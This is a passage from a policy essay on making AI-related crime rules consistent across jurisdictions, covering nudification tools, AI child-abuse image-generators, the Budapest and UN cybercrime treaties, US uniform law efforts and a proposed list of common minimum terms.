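All of these estimates show a fall, but the largest rest on few countries. The Convention took effect in only four countries in 2006, and the study left out one of them, Bosnia and Herzegovina, for lack of data. The 44% fall therefore comes from at most three countries (France, Norway and Ukraine). Only the 11 countries where the Convention took effect in 2004 or 2005 could have reached a fourth year under it by 2008. The fall may have grown over time, or those 11 countries may have differed from the others.

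In 2004, countries with the Convention in force had about 28% more attacks than expected, and in 2005 there was no clear difference. The decreases began in 2006. Police may have needed time to start using the new powers, but if the treaty by itself deterred attackers, it should not have been followed by an increase.

Domestic law is another possible explanation. Twenty of the 23 countries also introduced cybercrime laws in this period, often because the Convention required them to. The study adjusted for the number of these laws but could not measure how well the police enforced them. A government that joins a cybercrime treaty may also be spending more on investigators and network security.

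Displacement also makes the estimates harder to interpret. If an attacker switches from a French target to an Indian one, attacks fall in France and rise in the comparison group. The difference between the two groups exaggerates how many attacks the Convention prevented worldwide. Comparing only the 23 countries with one another reduces this problem. That test still found a fall of about 16%, and it is the most reassuring of these tests.

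Hui and colleagues also collected posts from a hacker forum, where some users discussed how borders affected their risk of prosecution. One correctly explained dual criminality in 2011, citing the Philippine virus case. Another wrote that the law in their country was "not developed enough for them to charge me". Others assumed that police would not bother with a foreign case, regardless of the law. Most of the posts date from after the study period, and people who boast on forums may not be typical, but the posts suggest that at least some offenders notice legal gaps.

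No independent team appears to have repeated the 2017 study. An earlier paper, Wang and Kim (2009), in *Cyber Attacks*, covered 62 countries from 2003 to 2007 and found that joining the Convention reduced attacks originating in a country by about 16% to 25%. This finding is more relevant to AI distributors because it concerns where offenders operate. But Wang and Kim also wrote the 2017 study, with a third author, so the two papers are not independent. Later research on these attacks has looked more at policing. *Infrastructure and influence*, for instance, used five years of attack data to evaluate police campaigns against the few administrators who keep the market running, and warnings aimed at potential customers.

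On this evidence, the Convention probably reduced attacks on its members somewhat and shifted some attacks to non-member countries. Nobody has measured whether its offence covering hacking tools reduced their supply.

### Eighty-two members and an unfinished protocol

The Philippines joined the Convention in 2018, eighteen years after the ILOVEYOU virus. Papua New Guinea became the 82nd member in May 2026, and 13 more countries had been invited to join by then (CADE's *Papua New Guinea joins Budapest Convention on cybercrime* (2026)). China, India and Russia are not members. Ireland and South Africa signed in the early 2000s but had not ratified the Convention by July 2026. Ireland's delay matters because several large technology companies have their European headquarters there.

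More countries have passed cybercrime laws as the convention's membership has grown. A Council of Europe survey found that 99 countries had specific powers for collecting electronic evidence largely in place by December 2023, compared with 50 countries eleven years earlier. The 99 included some countries that were not members of the convention. According to the survey, governments may hesitate to create powers that their police are not equipped to use.

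Mutual assistance is still slow when a request has to pass through two governments. A second protocol to the Convention, which opened for signature in May 2022, would let authorities in one member country request subscriber information, such as the name behind an account, directly from a company in another. Police could use it to ask a foreign model-sharing site who had uploaded an illegal adapter. This would help most with the many small cases that do not justify months of diplomatic work.

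Most members that want the Convention's Second Additional Protocol have signed it but not ratified it. CADE's *Costa Rica ratifies Second Additional Protocol to the Convention on Cybercrime* reports that Costa Rica was the fourth country to ratify, one short of the five needed for the protocol to take effect. Even so, 150 Italian judges and prosecutors attended a course covering the protocol in autumn 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026).

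### The UN Convention against Cybercrime

The UN General Assembly adopted a separate cybercrime treaty on 24 December 2024. Countries began signing it in Hanoi in October 2025, and it will take effect after 40 ratifications, as Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Budapest to Hanoi* (2025) notes. That seems a long way off, since Machine Herald (2026), an AI-written news site, reported only one ratification by May 2026. It also reported that a January meeting in Vienna had failed to agree on rules for the body that will oversee the treaty.

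A UN treaty could eventually include countries that will never join a treaty drafted in Europe. It would also create a permanent conference of its members and a secretariat, which the NUS Centre for International Law in Singapore considers an improvement on the Budapest Convention.

For AI images, though, the United Nations text has limits much like those of the Budapest Convention. Members may restrict the offence on child abuse material to material about an existing person, which would exclude wholly synthetic children. A new offence covers sharing intimate images of adults without consent, but it defines these images as recordings that were private when made. A fake nude based on a holiday photograph does not clearly fit that definition.

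The treaty also requires members to share electronic evidence of "serious crime", meaning any crime with a maximum sentence of at least four years. The English offence on child abuse image-generators, which has a five-year maximum, would qualify once it is in force, but the offence on nudification tools, which has a three-year maximum, would not. The Budapest Convention has no such threshold for sharing evidence, so it would be more useful to English police in a nudification case.

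Critics worry more about which offences meet the threshold. Each country decides its own sentences, so a government could punish online criticism with four years in prison and then ask other members for evidence of who wrote it. The University of Navarra's *The UN Convention for Cybercrime* (2026) describes concern about how authoritarian states would use the treaty. Its defenders can point to safeguards in the text. Under one article, nothing in the treaty permits governments to suppress freedom of expression, opinion, religion or assembly. A member may also refuse help for lack of dual criminality, or if it has substantial grounds to believe that the request was made to punish someone for their political opinions.

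These safeguards should work reasonably well when a repressive government sends a request to a country with independent courts. They are much weaker when two repressive governments want to help each other, because the UN treaty permits refusal but does not require it. Dual criminality, which in 2000 protected a man suspected of damaging computers around the world, may be the best protection under the UN treaty for a journalist whose work is a crime in only one of the two countries. A treaty that abolished dual criminality for every offence would remove both kinds of protection. The Budapest Convention's approach, in which countries agree on a list of crimes, preserve evidence quickly, and keep the right to refuse help with anything else, seems better to me.

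## What AI rules need to have in common

Members of the Budapest Convention agreed on a list of offences and on how to preserve evidence, and kept their own law on most other things. AI restrictions could probably work similarly. Every jurisdiction needs to forbid the worst conduct, because a ban fails when a supplier can operate from a place that has none. Some jurisdictions can have stricter rules without helping anyone escape the ban. Stricter rules can obstruct safety testing, however, because one country that withholds permission to test a model can stop an international company's test.

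### Nine cases compared

| Case | Main difference | Gap | Evidence that people used it | What narrowed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child abuse image-generators in the UK | Scotland's definition omits drawings and cartoons | Making a cartoon-only tool in Scotland | None | One Act for all three jurisdictions |
| Nudification tools in the UK | Only England and Wales ban supply | Making a tool in Scotland or Northern Ireland | None | English courts' likely power over sales to English customers |
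| Minnesota's nudification ban | Liability without knowledge or intent | Serving users outside the state, or from abroad | None measured | American courts' power over xAI |
| Model-sharing sites and nudification services | Regulators' powers cover one country each | Leaving one country and serving the rest | Services left Australia; Civitai blocked Britain | Worldwide changes to sites' own terms |
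| EU ban on nudification systems | National enforcement and criminal law | Making images privately; supplying from outside the EU | None yet, but Clearview's EU fines appear unpaid | One ban for 27 states |
| Frontier AI laws | Deadlines, audits and penalties | Almost none between the three states | None | Copied definitions |
| Age-verification laws | Half the states have no such law | Hiding one's location | Strong | National rules and a regulator, in Britain |
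| Gun files | New Jersey and California restrict files that Texas allows | Publishing from Texas | Yes, but nobody has measured the effect on printing | Screening of recipients |
| Cybercrime | Missing offences and limited cooperation | Operating from, or attacking, countries outside the Convention | Moderate | Common offences and fast preservation of evidence |

The best evidence that people exploit legal differences comes from pornography websites, where many Americans got around new state laws by hiding which state they were in. Even more of the viewing was on sites that ignored the laws, and identical laws would not have prevented that failure of enforcement. Nor would they have made Clearview pay its fines, since the countries that fined it already had nearly the same law.

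Defense Distributed openly publishes from Texas what New Jersey forbids, although it now turns away people in New Jersey. The evidence on cybercrime is more indirect. The suspect in the ILOVEYOU case benefited from a gap in Philippine law, but he already lived in Manila and had not moved there to exploit it. The shift of attacks to countries outside the Convention is a statistical estimate.

The evidence for the remaining gaps comes from the text of statutes. Nobody has reported a developer moving to Glasgow to build a nudification app, or an AI company moving its safety staff to New York to weaken their whistleblower protection. The lack of reports is weak evidence that the gaps are harmless, because most of these laws are very new and nobody seems to be collecting the data that would reveal such moves.

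Still, the people in the documented cases did not have to move. The viewers installed software, and the publisher was already in Texas. Many differences between laws help only people who emigrate, give up customers or keep the tool private. Legislators with limited time should probably start with those that people can exploit from home.

### Which elements have to match

| Element | Hosted service | Downloadable weights or adapter |
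|---|---|---|
| Definition of the tool | Common minimum that includes services | Common minimum that includes files |
| Acts covered | Common minimum | Common minimum; possession may vary |
| Purpose test | May vary for general models | Common minimum for single-purpose tools; variation is costly for general models |
| Defence for safety testing | Must match, or each place must recognise the others' permits | Same |
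| Reach over outside suppliers | Follows the customers | Must also cover uploads from home to people abroad |
| Duties on hosts | May vary | Common minimum |
| Evidence sharing | Must match | Must match |
| Start date | May vary | Should match |
| Penalties | May vary above a minimum | May vary above a minimum |

A site can supply an adapter to the whole world from any one jurisdiction where hosting it is legal, so every jurisdiction's definition of a forbidden tool has to include files. Britain's law covers "things", which include files, but the EU's term "AI systems" may not include them. The wording can differ, because dual criminality does not generally require matching statutes. But legislators who define a tool by its illegal output also need to agree on which output is illegal, or they will repeat the problem of cartoon images in Scotland.

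The common minimum should cover making, adapting, supplying and offering a tool. It should also cover creating and requesting images, because someone who can lawfully make fakes to order does not need to supply the tool. Laws on possession can vary more. A person who keeps a nudification adapter does little harm in other countries until they share or use it, and both would be crimes. Argentina and Andorra opted out of punishing possession of hacking tools, so requiring a possession offence could also lead fewer countries to join an agreement. The case for requiring one is stronger for child abuse tools, because police have good reason to act before anyone makes a picture.

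An app made only to undress people would fail England's purpose test, Scotland's proposed one and the EU's. The tests lead to different results mainly for general models, and a developer's options for complying then depend on how it distributes the model. xAI switched off a feature for Minnesotans without changing the rest of its service. A developer that publishes weights cannot confine a separate version to Minnesota, so it must satisfy the strictest test, exclude a territory in its licence or keep the model closed. Different purpose tests therefore burden developers of general open-weight models most, without making abuse much harder.

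Legal defences for testing AI models are the rules that most clearly need to match across countries. A test that ten countries allow is still a crime if some of the testers or servers are in an eleventh that prohibits it under criminal law. The UK plans one set of regulations for its three jurisdictions, whereas under the EU ban, whether a test is lawful depends on each member state's criminal law. Countries could keep their own licensing systems and agree that a test authorised by one of them is lawful in the others.

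A hosted service usually has customers, payments and advertisements in the places it serves, which give local courts good grounds to act. Someone who uploads a file for free download may have none of these ties. In that case the uploader's home jurisdiction has to act, so its law should forbid supplying a restricted tool even if every recipient lives abroad. Countries with several legal systems should also check that their rules on acts abroad cover acts in the country's other jurisdictions. England's rules, for example, cover a British developer in Lyon but not one in Glasgow.

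Uploaders can move a file to another host in minutes, so one host that ignores forbidden tools can undo the removals made by many others. The British tool offences protect hosts that remove a file promptly once they know what it is, but section 230 generally protects American hosts even if they do nothing. A common minimum would require hosts to remove forbidden tools when notified and keep the uploader's details. Countries could differ on whether hosts must also search for such tools. Regulators have less need to agree on rules for companies that run their own models, because those companies can meet different duties in different countries.

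Sharing evidence takes two governments, so a promise by only one achieves little. An agreement on AI should list its tool offences expressly, because the Convention gives members more room to refuse help with unlisted ones. A member such as Austria can refuse to preserve evidence of an unlisted offence if it expects the request to fail the dual criminality test, which requires the conduct to be a crime in both countries.

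Different start dates do little lasting harm with a hosted service, but people keep any file they download before the later ban begins. American states have made little attempt to coordinate their dates, even for images. WashU Law's *Explicit Images* includes a Hawaii law from June 2021 and an Idaho law from July 2026. A common date would help most with new models and less with existing adapters, which many people have already downloaded.

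Penalties don't need to be similar. New York can fine a frontier developer three times as much as California can for a repeated violation, and this gives nobody a reason to move. But maximum prison sentences have to be long enough for other countries to cooperate. England's three-year maximum for supplying a nudification tool would meet the Budapest Convention's one-year threshold for extradition, but not the UN treaty's four-year threshold for sharing evidence.

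### The Uniform Law Commission's record

The Uniform Law Commission has written identical laws for US states to adopt since 1892, when delegates from seven states held its first meeting. *Strengthening Federalism* (Stein, 2015) describes how it grew to include every state, the District of Columbia, Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands. Its members are lawyers appointed by the states, and they debate each draft section by section at two or more annual meetings. A draft needs the votes of at least twenty states for approval. Each legislature then decides whether to enact it.

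Legislatures do not have to adopt a uniform act, and those that do can change its text. APHSA (2024), an association of state human services agencies, contrasts uniform acts with interstate compacts, which are contracts that states can enforce against one another. A compact might suit evidence sharing, where each state needs to rely on the others.

The Uniform Law Commission's *Acts Overview* counts more than 300 acts, including the commercial code that standardised American business law. Every state adopted the commission's 1896 law on negotiable instruments, such as cheques, but only three states and part of a fourth adopted its 1928 act on business corporations, which the commission withdrew thirty years later. *Wisconsin's Role in the Uniform Law Commission* (2021), from that state's legislature, says the commission looks for subjects where uniformity is desirable and practicable, such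 as business deals across state lines and divorces between spouses who live in different states. Uniform AI rules may be desirable, but they will be hard to achieve while states disagree about what to regulate.

The Uniform Law Commission has dealt with a closely related subject, though. Its *Uniform Civil Remedies for Unauthorized Disclosure of Intimate Images Act* (2018) lets people sue someone who discloses, or threatens to disclose, a private intimate image of them without consent. The drafters thought the subject particularly suitable for uniform law because images cross state borders easily.

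Adoption has been slow. A witness told the Washington State Legislature in 2023 that seven states and Guam had adopted the act. Elizabeth Kent, one of the commission's Hawaii members, put the total at ten jurisdictions in February 2026, in a statement that appears alongside Chaine's *Testimony in Support of SB2448 SD1* (2026). Those ten apparently include Guam and the District of Columbia, whose council passed its own version in 2024, so the other eight would be states. Utah and Hawaii have enacted versions since. State legislatures moved much faster when they wrote their own criminal laws on the subject. A wave of legislation began in 2013, and 42 states had such laws by January 2019.

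The two newest versions also differ from each other.

| | Uniform act (2018) | Utah (2026) | Hawaii (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images covered | Actual photographs and recordings | Same | Also computer-generated images |
| State of mind | Knowledge; states may add recklessness | Knowledge only | Knew, or reasonably should have known, that the person expected privacy |
| Online services | Follows section 230 | Also exempts internet providers, search engines and cloud services in some circumstances | Follows section 230 |
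| Instruction to courts to promote uniformity | Yes | Yes | Removed |

The Utah Legislature's *Uniform Intimate Images Amendments* (2026) gives victims four years to sue after they discover, or should have discovered, a disclosure. The final version of Hawaii's law, reproduced in Civil Beat's *HB 1682* (2026), drops the word "uniform" from its title and generally gives adults eight years to sue.

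The argument in Hawaii was largely about AI. In April, the commission's lawyer, Jane Sternecky, asked senators to take "digital replicas" out of the bill and address deepfakes in separate legislation, because the uniform act concerns true depictions of a person. Her statement accompanies the Hawaii Department of the Attorney General's *Written Testimony of the Department of the Attorney General* (2026), which raised a related problem. The act protects images that were private when somebody made or obtained them, and a fake may not come from any private event. The legislature removed the phrase "digital replica" from the bill but kept computer-generated images and the privacy requirement, so a Hawaiian whose holiday photograph somebody has nudified might still have trouble suing under it. Civil Beat's *SB 2448* (2026) shows that a bill closer to the uniform text had stalled in committee in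 March.

Utah did roughly what Sternecky recommended. It kept the uniform act for real images and passed a separate law on counterfeit ones. The new law requires image-generation services to verify consent and remove material when notified, according to Best Law Firms' *State AI Regulation Continues to Tighten in Utah, Iowa, Connecticut and Colorado*. That approach is tidier than Hawaii's, but it leaves AI images outside the uniform act. Congress may deal with them first. The Senate has passed the *DEFIANCE Act of 2025*, which would strengthen victims' rights to relief over forged intimate images.

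Economists have been moderately encouraging about uniform acts. *An Economic Analysis of Uniform State Laws* (Ribstein and Kobayashi, 1996) found that states tended to adopt the commission's proposals where the benefits of uniformity outweighed its drawbacks. One such case is when several states' laws might govern the same conduct and the people affected cannot choose one of those laws by contract. Victims of nudification tools are in that position. States with small legislative budgets adopted more of the acts, perhaps because they needed help with drafting.

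A later article, Kobayashi's *The non-uniformity of uniform laws*, was more pessimistic, finding evidence in the commission's work on company law that the drafting process may undermine uniformity. Local politics can also change the text of a uniform act. In *Uniform Law Commission Approves Four New Acts at Annual Meeting*, the law firm Stradley Ronon expected that Pennsylvania would have to alter an act on debt judgments to satisfy a legal aid group in Philadelphia.

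### Other routes to consistency

Of all the routes, the UK Parliament's single Act on child abuse image-generators produced the closest match between jurisdictions' laws, about 14 months after the bill was introduced. This route needed the Scottish and Northern Irish governments to cooperate and a central parliament that could legislate for every jurisdiction. The Act still left a difference in how the laws treat cartoons, and Parliament did not use the same method for nudification tools.

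States can also copy one another without a central drafter. New York and Illinois both adopted California's main definitions within ten months of SB 53 becoming law, faster than the Uniform Law Commission could normally take a new act through two annual meetings. Copying works well when legislators want similar things and one state has already settled the political arguments. But it cannot bring in a state that does not want the law, and any state can amend its version later.

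A shared minimum standard can bind reluctant legislatures if somebody has the power to impose it. The EU's directive on violence against women binds nearly every member state. However, states have until June 2027 to comply, and the directive does not cover people who make images without sharing them. A treaty can include countries that share no parliament, but it is slow and full of exceptions. The Philippines, for example, joined the Budapest Convention eighteen years after the case that exposed the gap in its law.

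National regulators have had the quickest effect on distribution. eSafety got three nudification services out of Australia in about two months, without any change to state criminal law. A regulator can also turn one jurisdiction's offence into a rule for sites across the country, as Ofcom can under the Online Safety Act. This does not happen automatically for offences created by the Scottish Parliament, which is one reason to support the Faculty of Advocates' request that Scotland's new offences become priority offences under Ofcom's regime. However, a regulator can do little about someone who already has the file, and a service removed from one country may keep running everywhere else.

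These routes suit different elements. A regulator can deal with hosts now, while legislatures raise their criminal laws to a common minimum and governments negotiate over evidence. Waiting for a single agreement that covers everything would mostly benefit the people who supply the tools.

### The case against uniformity

Nobody yet knows which AI rules work best. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Proposal to Passage* counted 27 AI laws enacted in 14 American states between 2023 and 2025, and described them as experiments in what to regulate. If every state had copied the Uniform Law Commission's text in 2018, all of them would have a law that omits deepfakes. Differences between states' laws also make research possible. Economists could measure the effect of age-verification laws only because states introduced them at different times.

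This is a good argument against a complete uniform code, but a weaker one against a shared minimum standard. Minnesota can try strict liability while England tries a defence of reasonable steps, as long as both forbid apps whose only function is to undress people in images. Experiments are also of limited use if nobody measures the results, and so far nobody has measured those of nudification bans.

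Legal systems also differ for good reasons. A country with a broad law on privacy or harassment may not need a new AI offence, just as Scotland may not need a new offence of spiking drinks. An agreement should therefore specify the conduct that each country must be able to punish and let legislators decide whether that requires a new statute.

Another worry is that the strictest jurisdiction's rules will end up applying everywhere. Lancieri and colleagues describe how companies sometimes follow one demanding standard worldwide because making separate products costs too much. Apple, for example, put USB-C sockets on all its new iPhones after the EU required them there. Lancieri and colleagues consider the effect on welfare ambiguous, since other countries get a rule that their own voters did not choose. Hosted AI services can often avoid this by offering different features in different countries,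 but developers of open-weight models cannot. A strict rule on weights in one large market could therefore deprive people elsewhere of a useful model.

A floor does not remove this problem, because any country may exceed it. Countries could agree on a ceiling for some duties on developers of general models, but that would probably be much harder to negotiate than a ban on single-purpose tools. Lancieri and colleagues expect that the United States and the EU will neither fully harmonise their AI rules nor impose them on each other, largely because governments are competing for an important industry. They also warn that companies can encourage a country to keep its rules lax by sharing the gains, as technology firms did by bringing jobs and exports to Ireland. Few governments have anything comparable to gain from nudification apps, so rules on those should be easier to agree on.

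These cases give the most support to the objection that uniform rules may be weak everywhere. New York weakened its penalties to match California's frontier law, and all three states' laws have the same gap for small companies that modify open-weight models. Countries that join a treaty can opt out of the parts they dislike. Negotiators tend to settle on what the most reluctant participant will accept, which is tolerable for a minimum standard but dangerous for a uniform law that stops anyone from going further. Federal preemption would carry this risk if Congress replaced state AI laws with something weaker.

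### A short list tested on three tools

The following terms would close most of the important gaps:

1. Each jurisdiction makes it a crime to make, adapt, supply or offer a program, file or service intended primarily to produce realistic sexual images of children, or realistic intimate images of real adults without reliable checks on consent. The maximum sentence is at least one year.
2. Creating or requesting such an image of a child, or of an adult who has not consented, is also a crime.
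3. The tool offence covers services that foreign companies offer to local customers, and files that local people upload for use abroad.
4. Hosts remove a forbidden tool promptly on notice and keep the uploader's details.
5. Authorities preserve evidence for one another before they settle whether their offences match.
6. A safety test that one participating jurisdiction has authorised is lawful in the others.
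7. Bans on downloadable tools start on the same day.

If the owner of a subscription app that undresses people in photographs lives in a participating jurisdiction, the police there can charge them even if every customer is abroad. Today, an owner in Belfast commits no tool offence under Northern Irish law. If the owner lives somewhere that has not joined, an arrest is unlikely, but the app still needs customers to find it and pay for it, so regulators can put pressure on the app stores, search engines and payment companies involved. The list works well in this case, and most of its benefit comes from the first and third terms.

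It does much less about a general image model that sometimes produces nudes. The developer did not intend the model primarily for that use, so only the person who makes the picture commits a crime. Each jurisdiction can add its own duty to install safeguards on a hosted model, and the company can adjust its service to comply. But safeguards on an open-weight model have to be in place before release, and users may be able to remove them afterwards. A common duty to build in safeguards would fill part of this gap. Governments would first have to choose between something like Minnesota's strict liability and the EU's test of reasonable precautions, and they have little evidence yet to guide that choice.

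Finally, suppose someone in Texas uploads a nudification adapter to a free site abroad, and a man in Leeds downloads it and makes a fake nude of a colleague. If all three places have accepted the terms, the site must delete the file and preserve the uploader's details, Texas can prosecute the uploader, and English police can charge the man in Leeds. If the site's country has not joined, the upload is still a crime in Texas, but the police there may never learn who did it. British regulators could ask a court to make internet providers block the site, but some users would get round the block. Anyone who had already downloaded the adapter would still have a working copy, and the police would usually not find out until one of its pictures was discovered.
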